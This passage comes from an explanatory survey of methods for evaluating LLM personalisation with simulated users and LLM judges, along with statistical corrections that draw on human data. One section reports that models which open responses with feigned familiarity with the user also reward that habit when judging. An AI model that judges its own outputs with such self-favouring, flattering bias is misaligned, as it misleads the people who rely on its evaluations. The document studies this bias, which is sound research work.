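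The two groups didn't have quite the same task either. People were told not to spend too long on each summary, which could explain part of the difference in length. They were also asked to include an open question for the children, while the simulated users were not. A participant who made no edits may have thought the summary was perfect, or may just have been tired. People's ratings of how appropriate a summary was correlated at only 0.37 with BERTScore.

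The experiment concerns how people write for an assigned audience, which may differ from what they like to read. It is still a useful warning for simulating users' stylistic preferences, because a simulated user whose style is more extreme and consistent than a person's will make any method that learns from it look better than it would with real people.

### When simulated users make every system look better

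Two studies of AI agents that handle customer requests found similar problems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks that researchers usually give to simulated customers. The simulators were too cooperative and showed little frustration or ambiguity, which raised the agents' success rates above those with real people. The simulators also gave more positive feedback than people did.

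Simulated users can inflate scores without changing how systems rank. If they add 10 points to every system's success rate, the best system stays best. But the ranking can change if one system copes well with confused or annoyed people and another does well only with patient ones, because cooperative simulated users hide that difference. A personalised assistant could have the same weakness if it depends on users who state their preferences clearly.

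The choice of simulator also affects the results. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent was always GPT-4o, but its success rate differed by nearly 9 points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. A 5-point gap between two methods therefore means little if researchers tested them with different simulated users. Using the same simulator for both methods makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show that tests with people would give the same result.

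Confidence intervals don't cover the difference between simulated and real users unless the researcher includes human data. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) reports persona simulations for twelve industry partners and states that its intervals describe variation within the simulation, not the difference from real users.

### Personalised responses that people did not prefer

Simulated users and LLM judges may also rate personalised responses higher than people do. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) examined this using 550 conversations from 50 real users. It divided personalisation into three stages. A model extracts facts and preferences from a user's past conversations, such as "is a Java developer" or "prefers bullet points", then decides which of them matter for a new prompt, and then uses those to write a response. The same three annotators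 made all the human judgments (5,949 on extraction, 11,919 on relevance and 1,101 on responses).

In the first stage, Llama-3.3-70B extracted attributes from real conversations and from three synthetic datasets. Compared with the synthetic data, the annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the attributes from real conversations. The most common fault, in 54% of the doubtful cases, was overgeneralising, such as concluding that someone "is learning French" because they once asked for a translation. In another case, the model attributed the five years of marketing experience in a fictional cover letter to the user. Simulated users tend to reveal their assigned traits clearly, so a system tested only on them rarely has to ignore misleading evidence.

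For the second stage, the annotators and five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether each attribute should affect the answer to a given prompt. The annotators said yes about 20% of the time and the models 40–60%. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching answers and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. These are the average values:

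| Comparison | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|
| Person with person | 0.426 |
| Model with model | 0.597 |
| Model with person | 0.300 |

The models agreed with each other more than they agreed with people, and more than people agreed with each other. Judges made by different developers can therefore share a bias that people don't have.

Much of the disagreement with people comes from the models marking too many attributes as relevant. Suppose a person marks 20% of attributes as relevant and a model marks 50%, including all of the person's. They agree on 70% of attributes and would agree on 50% by chance, so κ is only 0.4. The actual average κ, 0.300, is not far below that. Training on the human judgments helped a lot. Of the attributes Qwen3-4B marked as relevant, people also considered 27% relevant before training and 61% after.

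In the third stage, the models wrote responses using the attributes that most annotators had called relevant. Annotators and LLM judges compared each one with a generic response, on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer generic) to 5 (strongly prefer personalised). People rated 54.6% of the personalised responses no better than the generic ones, a figure that includes ties. The table gives each judge's average rating and its Spearman correlation with the annotators' average ratings:

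| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.18 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.02 | 0.376 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.362 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.312 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.182 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.111 |

Gemma's average is the closest to people's, but its ratings of individual responses are almost unrelated to theirs. Llama exaggerates the benefit of personalisation more than any other judge, yet it is among the best at identifying which responses people liked more. A constant exaggeration is easy to correct by subtracting it, but a judge that gets the average right and ranks the responses in the wrong order is much harder to correct.

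The correlations are low, but people didn't agree much either, with an average correlation of 0.325 between two annotators. If that is typical, a fourth person's ratings would have a correlation of about 0.44 with the average of the first three. The best LLM judges are somewhat below this level, so a large part of the problem is that people differ about what counts as good personalisation. Reward models that Zhang, Liu and August trained on the human ratings did no better, at around 0.3.

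Model ratings can differ from people's because some models reward responses for pretending to know the user, as the judge described earlier did. Some models often open responses with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning", and the models that did this most when writing also tended to reward it most when judging. People's ratings differed by only 0.03 points between responses that mentioned an attribute and those that didn't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 erred in the other direction, rating such responses 0.39 points lower. The pattern is suggestive at best because it comes from only five models, but it is another reason not to let a model judge its own personalised responses.

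The annotators in this study had not written the conversations themselves. They judged what somebody with a given attribute would want, and the researchers averaged their answers, so a user might have liked a response much more than the three annotators did. Many of the attributes also concerned content rather than style. The results are therefore better evidence that LLM judges overrate personalisation than that real users don't benefit from it.

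### Do simulated users differ as much as people?

The best evidence on the spread between users, which matters most for personalisation, comes from a related task, choosing between visual designs. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) collected 29 studies in which companies had asked people to choose between designs such as app screens or page layouts, with 2,073 people and 78 choice tasks in total. GPT-4.1 received the same images and questions and simulated the participants in two ways. One prompt described the whole audience and asked for a batch of 20 answers, and the other described a single person and asked for one answer.

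They measured variety with normalised entropy, which is 1 if all designs are equally popular and 0 if everyone chooses the same one. The last column translates each average into an equivalent split between two designs:

| | Entropy | Equivalent split |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.86 | 72–28 |
| GPT-4.1, whole audience at once | 0.93 | 65–35 |
| GPT-4.1, one person at a time | 0.28 | 95–5 |

When GPT-4.1 simulated individuals, nearly all of them chose the same design, and their choices differed significantly from people's in 91% of tasks. With the whole-audience prompt, the results differed significantly from people's in 44% of tasks, and preferences looked slightly more divided than they really were. This prompt predicted people's favourite design in 53% of tasks. Removing the details about the audience made hardly any difference, so the more realistic spread of choices probably came from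 asking for many answers at once rather than from knowledge of the audience.

Both kinds of prompt cause problems for research on personalisation. A single prompt for the whole audience gives a more realistic spread of answers, but those answers don't belong to lasting individuals whose preferences a system could learn. Separate prompts give each user an identity but can make the users nearly identical.

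The newer GPT-5.2 picked people's favourite in 65% of tasks, and its choices differed significantly from theirs in 38%. Kuric and colleagues conclude that a newer model doesn't solve the problem, because the changes from the older model were not statistically significant. However, with only 78 tasks, a real improvement of 12 points could easily fail to reach significance. Either way, the remaining errors are large enough to justify caution.

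*Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) found a similar collapse when simulated characters each made one choice in a separate call. By the paper's threshold, their combined choices collapsed towards a single option 85% of the time. In a scenario about food, 96% of the characters chose the same option, and few groups of people would agree that closely. The experiment compared two ways of simulating a population, so it can't show how closely either matches real people.

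Giving simulated users opposite stylistic instructions should make them less likely to be too alike on the assigned traits, but they can still be too alike on others. The kind of spillover that Ren and colleagues call the neutrality gap can also create differences that don't exist among people.

Real users aren't necessarily more varied than simulated ones. Zhang, Liu and August measured how much the extracted attributes differed between users, with higher scores meaning more variety. A public collection of real chatbot conversations, in which many users only asked about coding, scored 0.656, within the range of the three synthetic datasets (0.649 to 0.706). A subset of 5,000 users from the collection scored 0.737, but the researchers had selected them partly for being different from each other.

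None of these measures separates lasting differences in taste from inconsistent choices. In the design studies, each person chose once per task, so an entropy of 0.86 could come from two firm camps or from people who were mostly undecided. Separating the two takes several choices from each person. Suppose user $u$ chooses the formal response with probability $p_u$ and judges $n$ pairs. The variance of the observed shares is then

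$$\text{Var}(\text{observed share}) = \text{Var}(p_u) + \frac{\text{average of } p_u(1 - p_u)}{n}$$

The share of pairs in which a user chooses the formal response varies between users, partly because their preferences differ and partly by chance. If every user has a 60% chance of choosing the formal response and judges 20 pairs, chance alone gives these shares a standard deviation of about 11 points. If 60% of users always choose it and 40% never do, the standard deviation is 49 points. A researcher can have people and simulated users judge the same 20 pairs, subtract the variance due to chance from each group's total, and compare what remains. If the standard deviation is 25 points for people and 45 for simulated users, individual simulated users stick to one style far more consistently than people do, even if both groups choose the formal response 60% of the time on average.

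## From an even design to a real population

Every result from a simulated population depends on numbers that its designer chose. To learn what such a result implies for real users, a researcher has to replace those numbers with measurements of people:

| Setting | In the 84-user population | Among real users |
|---|---|---|
| Which traits matter | Seven named traits | Possibly others, such as formatting |
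| Share of users at each pole | Equal | Often lopsided |
| Strength of each preference | Left to GPT-4o | Often weak |
| Correlation between traits | None | Likely for some pairs, such as formal and serious |
| Stability | The same for every prompt, forever | May change with the task or over time |

Analysing the simulated choices can't fill in the last column, because it only recovers the proportions the designers chose, plus any error the judge made. If the designers had given 20 users a preference for formality and 4 a preference for informality, instead of 12 each, a perfect analysis would have found that 83% of users with a preference favour formality.

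*Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* lists five ways to choose simulated users, and only one takes its proportions from data on people. The paper's car-assistant study used two versions of each of 50 personas. One version volunteered its travel preferences, and the other revealed them only when asked. When the task was to cancel a stop, the assistant satisfied the preferences of the forthcoming versions 18 to 44 percentage points more often, depending on the model that played the users. This comparison is useful for finding a weakness in the assistant, but the designers made exactly half the users forthcoming, so the study can't show how many drivers the weakness would affect.

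### How much personalisation could gain

The value of personalisation depends on what share of users prefers each pole of a trait and how strongly they prefer it. Suppose users divide on one trait, with a minority share q preferring one pole and the rest preferring the other. Each user chooses the response at their preferred pole with the same probability c, called choice consistency.

A system that gives everyone the popular style satisfies majority users with probability c and minority users with probability 1 − c. A perfectly personalised system satisfies everyone with probability c. The gain from personalisation is therefore

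$$c - \big[(1-q)c + q(1-c)\big] = q(2c-1)$$

| Population | q | c | Best single style | Personalised | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even design, perfectly consistent | 50% | 1.0 | 50% | 100% | 50 points |
| Small minority, perfectly consistent | 15% | 1.0 | 85% | 100% | 15 points |
| Small minority, inconsistent | 15% | 0.7 | 64% | 70% | 6 points |

If the last row describes real users, the even design overstates the benefit more than eightfold, although the system works perfectly in both cases.

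Some common measures hide this difference. If a personalised system gives majority users the same responses as the single-style system, all its wins and losses come from the minority. With ties counted as half a win, its win rate is 75% in the first row and 53% in the last. But the ratio of wins to losses, which ignores ties, is c/(1 − c) and doesn't depend on q. At a consistency of 0.7, the ratio is 2.3 whether the minority is half the population or 1% of it.

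The formula is a special case of the two-response game that Barreto and colleagues describe. If z is the probability that a randomly drawn user prefers the first response, the best expected reward is on the left for a player who sees the user first and on the right for one who doesn't:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(z, 1-z)\big] \ge \max\big(\mathbb{E}[z],\, 1-\mathbb{E}[z]\big)$$

Knowing the user can't lower the expected reward, because the player can ignore the information, but it doesn't always raise it. If half the users choose the polite reply 95% of the time and the other half choose it 60% of the time, their tastes differ, but the polite reply is still the better choice for every user. Personalisation would help only if some users chose the other reply more than half the time.

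When the two groups differ in consistency, the gain is the smaller of q(2c − 1) for the minority and the corresponding product for the majority. Suppose 85% of users choose concise replies 55% of the time, while the other 15% always choose verbose ones. Verbose is then the best single style, even though most users lean towards concise. Personalisation gains 8.5 points over it. Counting how many users lean each way therefore isn't enough to identify the best single style or measure the gain.

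These figures assume that the system always identifies the user's pole correctly. If it is wrong about a share e of users in each group, and always acts on its guess, the gain becomes

$$(q - e)(2c - 1)$$

With perfectly consistent users and an error rate of 20%, personalisation gains 30 points in an even population but loses 5 points when the minority is 15%. The system mislabels so many majority users that only 41% of the people it labels as minority users belong to the minority. A system given the minority's size would keep using the popular style for everyone until it had stronger evidence. Any guess better than chance helps in an even population, so testing on an even population won't reveal that a system acts too readily on weak evidence.

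### What human data show about style

To put realistic values into these formulas, a researcher needs data on how people's stylistic preferences differ. Ryan and colleagues offer one source in their 2025 benchmark of 854 users, 723 from PRISM and 131 from Chatbot Arena, the former name of LMArena. Their method asks a language model to explain a user's choices, keeps the explanations that help predict the same user's other choices, and turns them into a written persona. The team then had a language model group the Chatbot Arena personas by theme. In this table, the groups are sorted roughly into presentation and content:

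| Kind of preference | Groups, with the number of personas |
|---|---|
| Mostly presentation | Structured information (82), clear and concise (46), emotional communication (26), humour and playfulness (8) |
| Mostly content | Accuracy and precision (73), balanced perspectives (60), practical advice (22), social and environmental concerns (8) |
| Could be either | Analytical depth (93), curious learner (79), creativity appreciation (35), immersive experiences (26), rich storytelling (23) |

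The list shows how much a designer's seven traits can miss, but the counts aren't population shares. They add up to 581, far more than the number of users, so the groups presumably overlap. The groups also don't come in opposite pairs. For example, 46 personas are in "clear and concise", but there is no group for people who prefer verbose replies, so the list doesn't show how many of them there are.

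The benchmark also selects for disagreement. Only about 1% of the 13,383 users in the original Chatbot Arena data remain. Ryan and colleagues kept users with at least five comparisons, prompts that GPT-4o mini classified as suitable for personalisation, and response pairs on which five automated judges disagreed. This makes the benchmark harder, but an estimate of q based on it would probably be too high.

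The personas are only loosely tied to individuals. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot, and Ryan and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to check whether each persona matched its owner's statement. The check found a strong match for 56% of the personas written by Llama-3.3-70B, but also for 46–47% of personas paired with a random participant, which suggests that many of the descriptions would fit almost anybody.

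Predictions of users' choices also leave it unclear how much individuals differ. A reward model based on Llama-3.3-70B and trained without personalisation predicted 63.5% of PRISM choices and 71.5% of Chatbot Arena choices. Adding personas raised these figures to 64.0% and 72.2%, gains well within the margin of error. Users may have differed little in ways the model could use, or they may have made too few comparisons to reveal their tastes (a median of 7 per Chatbot Arena user and 22 per PRISM user).

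None of this isolates style, because the two responses in a pair usually also differ in content. The Community Alignment data come closer to doing so, since many people judged the same pairs. Movva and colleagues estimated from these data that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists. By the gain formula, adapting this trait could satisfy users at most 18 percentage points more often, or about 7 points if their consistency is 0.7.

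Even there, a response with bullet points may also contain more advice, and the analysis allowed for length but not for every other difference between the responses. The cleanest evidence would come from many people judging pairs of responses with the same content but different styles, and returning later to judge more. Ryan and colleagues call for a large dataset of returning users, and wrote in 2025 that no such data existed in academia.

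### Measuring shares and consistency

A researcher can estimate q and c for a single trait with a small study of this kind. Suppose 64% of people choose the concise version of an answer and 36% the verbose one. Some of the verbose choices came from people who usually prefer concise answers, so 36% is not a reliable estimate of the minority's size.

Asking the same people again separates the two. A person with consistency c makes the same choice twice with probability A = c² + (1 − c)². If s is the share of choices for the popular style, then

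$$c = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}, \qquad q = \frac{c - s}{2c - 1}$$

If 58% of people repeat their choice, c is 0.70 and q is (0.70 − 0.64)/0.40, or 15%. These are the values in the last row of the gain table, where personalisation adds 6 points.

The estimate assumes that everyone is equally consistent and that the second choice is independent of the first. People who remember their first answer will seem more consistent than they are. With 300 people and one repeated pair each, the 95% interval for c would run from about 0.61 to 0.76, so it is better to have each person judge several pairs. Repeating some pairs after an hour and others after a month would show whether preferences drift. Including several kinds of prompt would show whether preferences depend on the task.

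### Reweighting and refitting the simulated users

Once the human shares are known, the simplest correction is to give each combination of traits its real weight. The invented two-trait example from the discussion of factorial designs had four win rates, which averaged 60%. Suppose a survey finds these shares:

| User | Win rate | Share in the design | Share among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, formal | 80% | 25% | 50% |
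| Concise, informal | 70% | 25% | 30% |
| Verbose, formal | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Verbose, informal | 30% | 25% | 5% |

The reweighted win rate is 0.50 × 80 + 0.30 × 70 + 0.15 × 60 + 0.05 × 30, or 71.5%. Reweighting reduces precision because some users count for much more than others. If the design had 25 users of each kind and their results were equally noisy, the 100 users would give an estimate about as precise as 68 equally weighted ones. With simulated users, a researcher can easily recover the lost precision by generating more of the common kinds.

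The survey has to measure how common each combination of traits is, not just each trait separately. Suppose people divide evenly on both traits, but 80% of those who prefer concise replies also prefer formal ones, and 80% of those who prefer verbose replies prefer informal ones. The average win rate is then 57%. If the correlation runs the other way, the average is 63%. The correlation changes the average because the effect of one trait on the system's win rate depends on the other trait.

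Demographic shares are easier to find than trait shares, but they are a poor substitute. When Ryan and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B the demographic details of PRISM participants, it predicted 53.9% of their choices, compared with 54.4% without any details and 57.8% with examples of their past choices.

Reweighting the 84 users can't add types of user that the design left out, such as people who care about three traits or about bulleted lists. Reweighting also leaves each user's behaviour unchanged, so if the judge makes every concise user far too decisive, the reweighted population will be too decisive as well.

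Fitting the strength of preferences to human data addresses that last problem. A consistency of 0.7 corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If the simulated users' typical gap is 6.3, the smallest median that Ren and colleagues found, the researcher would divide every gap by about 7.4. But dividing every gap by the same number doesn't change how much each trait matters relative to the others. To adjust that, the researcher can fit a model that gives each person a weight for every trait, estimate how the weights vary and correlate across people, and draw the simulated users' weights from the same distribution. This requires several choices from each person on every trait, and the fitted weights describe only the tasks and period that the data covers.

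### Correcting an average with a human sample

Even a well-fitted population will differ from people in ways that nobody has modelled. Hullman and colleagues set out two conditions for using simulated answers without further correction. The first is that the language model must not have been trained on the scenarios used to check it, or its accuracy on them will overstate its accuracy elsewhere. Ryan and colleagues suspected this problem when the Gemini 2.5 models did unusually well on Chatbot Arena data, which is public.

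The second condition is that the model's errors must not distort the quantity under study. High accuracy doesn't guarantee this. Suppose simulated users overstate satisfaction by 5 points among people who prefer concise replies and understate it by 5 points among people who prefer verbose ones. In an evenly split population the errors average zero, but the estimated difference between the groups is wrong by 10 points. In one example that Hullman and colleagues cite, simulated labels with 90% accuracy produced an estimate with a bias of roughly 30% and 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

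Statistical calibration avoids the second condition by measuring the error on a human sample. In prediction-powered inference (PPI), each of n people answers a question, and a simulated counterpart answers it too. A further N simulated users, drawn from the same population, also answer. The corrected average is

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y - \lambda\,\big(\bar f_n - \bar f_N\big)$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the average human answer, $\bar f_n$ is the average answer of those people's simulated counterparts, and $\bar f_N$ is the average answer of the additional simulated users. The researcher chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible.

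For example, suppose 55% of 200 people prefer the personalised response, compared with 70% of their simulated counterparts and 66% of 5,000 further simulated users. With λ = 1, the estimate is 55 − (70 − 66), or 51%. The simulation's 15-point exaggeration appears in both simulated averages, so it cancels out. The simulation contributes only the 4-point difference between those averages, which suggests that these 200 people are slightly easier to please than the population as a whole. With λ = 0, the estimate is the human average, 55%.

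How much this helps depends on the correlation ρ between simulated and human answers. For a simple average with the best λ, the effective sample size, meaning the number of people who would give the same precision on their own, is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2 \,\frac{N}{N+n}}$$

Hullman and colleagues report a study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. By this formula, that gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. The best LLM judges of personalised responses had a similar correlation with people's average ratings, so the gain for style is unlikely to be much larger. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether a researcher with enough human answers to measure the simulation's error would be just as happy using those answers alone.

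PPI requires the people and the simulated users to come from the same population, so a researcher who uses an evenly crossed design must reweight it first. PPI also corrects only the average that people helped to measure. The simulated users can still be wrong about who prefers which response, and a correction measured on recipe questions may not hold for medical ones.

### Predicting a new experiment

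Developers would most like to test a new system on simulated users alone. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) examines when this can give the right answer. An A/B test randomly assigns people to one of two versions of a product and compares the results. The paper treats a simulated answer as a surrogate, or stand-in, for the human answer, much as a medical trial might measure blood pressure instead of waiting for heart attacks.

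The researcher uses earlier human data to learn a calibration function

$$\mu(x, y^*) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid X = x,\; Y^* = y^*\,]$$

μ is the average human rating Y for people with characteristics x whose simulated rating was y\*. For example, if μ = 1.5 + 0.5y\*, simulated ratings of 4.2 for a personalised system and 3.4 for an ordinary one become 3.6 and 3.2, so the estimated effect shrinks from 0.8 to 0.4. The simulated ratings don't need to be accurate, but two assumptions have to hold.

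**Surrogacy** means that, given a person's characteristics and simulated rating, knowing which version they saw doesn't help predict the human rating. Personalised responses could easily violate this, because some LLM judges reward apparent familiarity with the user more than people do. Among responses that the simulated users rate 4, people may then like the personalised ones less than the ordinary ones, in which case no single calibration function can be right for both.

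**Comparability** means that the relationship between simulated and human ratings is the same in the new experiment as in the calibration data. The new experiment must also stay within the range of users and simulated ratings covered by that data. A new kind of task, a shift in people's tastes, or a different judge model or prompt could change this relationship.

Using the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of headline experiments, Persson and colleagues found that raw simulated answers recovered only 39% of the effect on people. A flexible calibration function closed the gap. Many other studies have found that simulations exaggerate effects, but here the simulation understated the effect, so a researcher can't assume that the true effect is smaller than the simulated one.

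Researchers can partly check surrogacy with human data from past experiments. They fit the calibration function on some of the data, predict the human ratings in the rest, and average the errors separately for each version. If the predictions average 0.3 too high for personalised responses and 0.3 too low for ordinary ones, and chance can't explain the errors, surrogacy has failed. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the assumption may hold for old systems but not for a new one.

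Persson and colleagues also derive a bound for the case where the new simulated data differ from the calibration data. If human answers lie between −B and B, the calibrated effect can change by at most

$$2B\,(\mathrm{TV}_0 + \mathrm{TV}_1)$$

TV₀ and TV₁ are the total variation distances between the old and new data for each version, counting both the users' characteristics and their simulated ratings. With choices coded as −½ and +½, distances of 0.1 each allow a change of up to 20 points. To keep the possible change below the 6-point gain in the earlier example, the two distances would have to add up to less than 0.06. The bound is a worst case, and it doesn't cover a change in the relationship between simulated and human ratings.

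Randomness in the simulated answers causes a further problem. If a judge gives different ratings each time, a calibration function fitted to single ratings will make the effect look too small. When the calibration is linear, the estimate shrinks by the factor

$$R_K = \frac{V}{V + \sigma^2/K}$$

Here V is the variance of the judge's average rating among people with the same characteristics, σ² is the variance between repeated ratings, and K is the number of ratings averaged. If V and σ² are equal, the estimated effect is half the true effect with one rating and 91% of it with ten. In a deliberately noisy simulation by Persson and colleagues, the true effect was 0.30, and the estimate was about 0.02 with one rating and 0.28 with 200. Averaging reduces random error but not a bias that every rating shares.

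### When the volunteers aren't typical

Corrections based on human data can inherit the faults of the human sample, such as volunteers who all come from Harvard and MIT. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose an estimator for such cases. It combines a model that predicts human ratings, partly from simulated ones, with weights that make the human sample resemble the target population:

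$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i} \hat\mu_i + \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{j} \hat\alpha_j\,(Y_j - \hat\mu_j)$$

The first sum averages the predictions $\hat\mu$ over the target population. The second corrects that average using the prediction errors for the people who gave ratings, each weighted by $\hat\alpha$. The weight is larger for people who are rarer in the sample than in the target population, or who belong to a group that often drops out.

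Suppose 80 of 100 raters have technical jobs, compared with half the target population. Personalised responses satisfy 60% of technical people and 40% of the others, so the true figure is 50%, but the raters' unweighted average is 56%. If the prediction model wrongly predicts 60% for everyone, correct weights lower the estimate by 10 points to 50%. If the weights are wrong but the predictions are right, there is no average error to correct, and the estimate is again 50%. This is why statisticians call the estimator doubly robust. If both are wrong, with a prediction of 60% for everyone and all weights set to 1, the estimate is 56%.

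Guerdan and colleagues tested the estimator on one fully synthetic dataset and two based partly on human ratings, including PRISM. As they made the human sample less representative, the estimator's confidence intervals stayed reliable for longer than those of PPI-based methods, which assume a representative sample. The approach can also estimate the variance of ratings, not just their average, but that variance mixes lasting differences in taste with inconsistent choices.

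The estimator assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would, on average, rate the same response alike in the sample and in the target population. If the researcher records only age and occupation, and the volunteers like concise answers more than other people of their age and occupation do, neither the predictions nor the weights can correct for the difference. Weights also can't account for a group that had no chance of taking part. Giving both the raters and a representative sample of users a short questionnaire about stylistic preferences would make the assumption more plausible than using demographic details alone.
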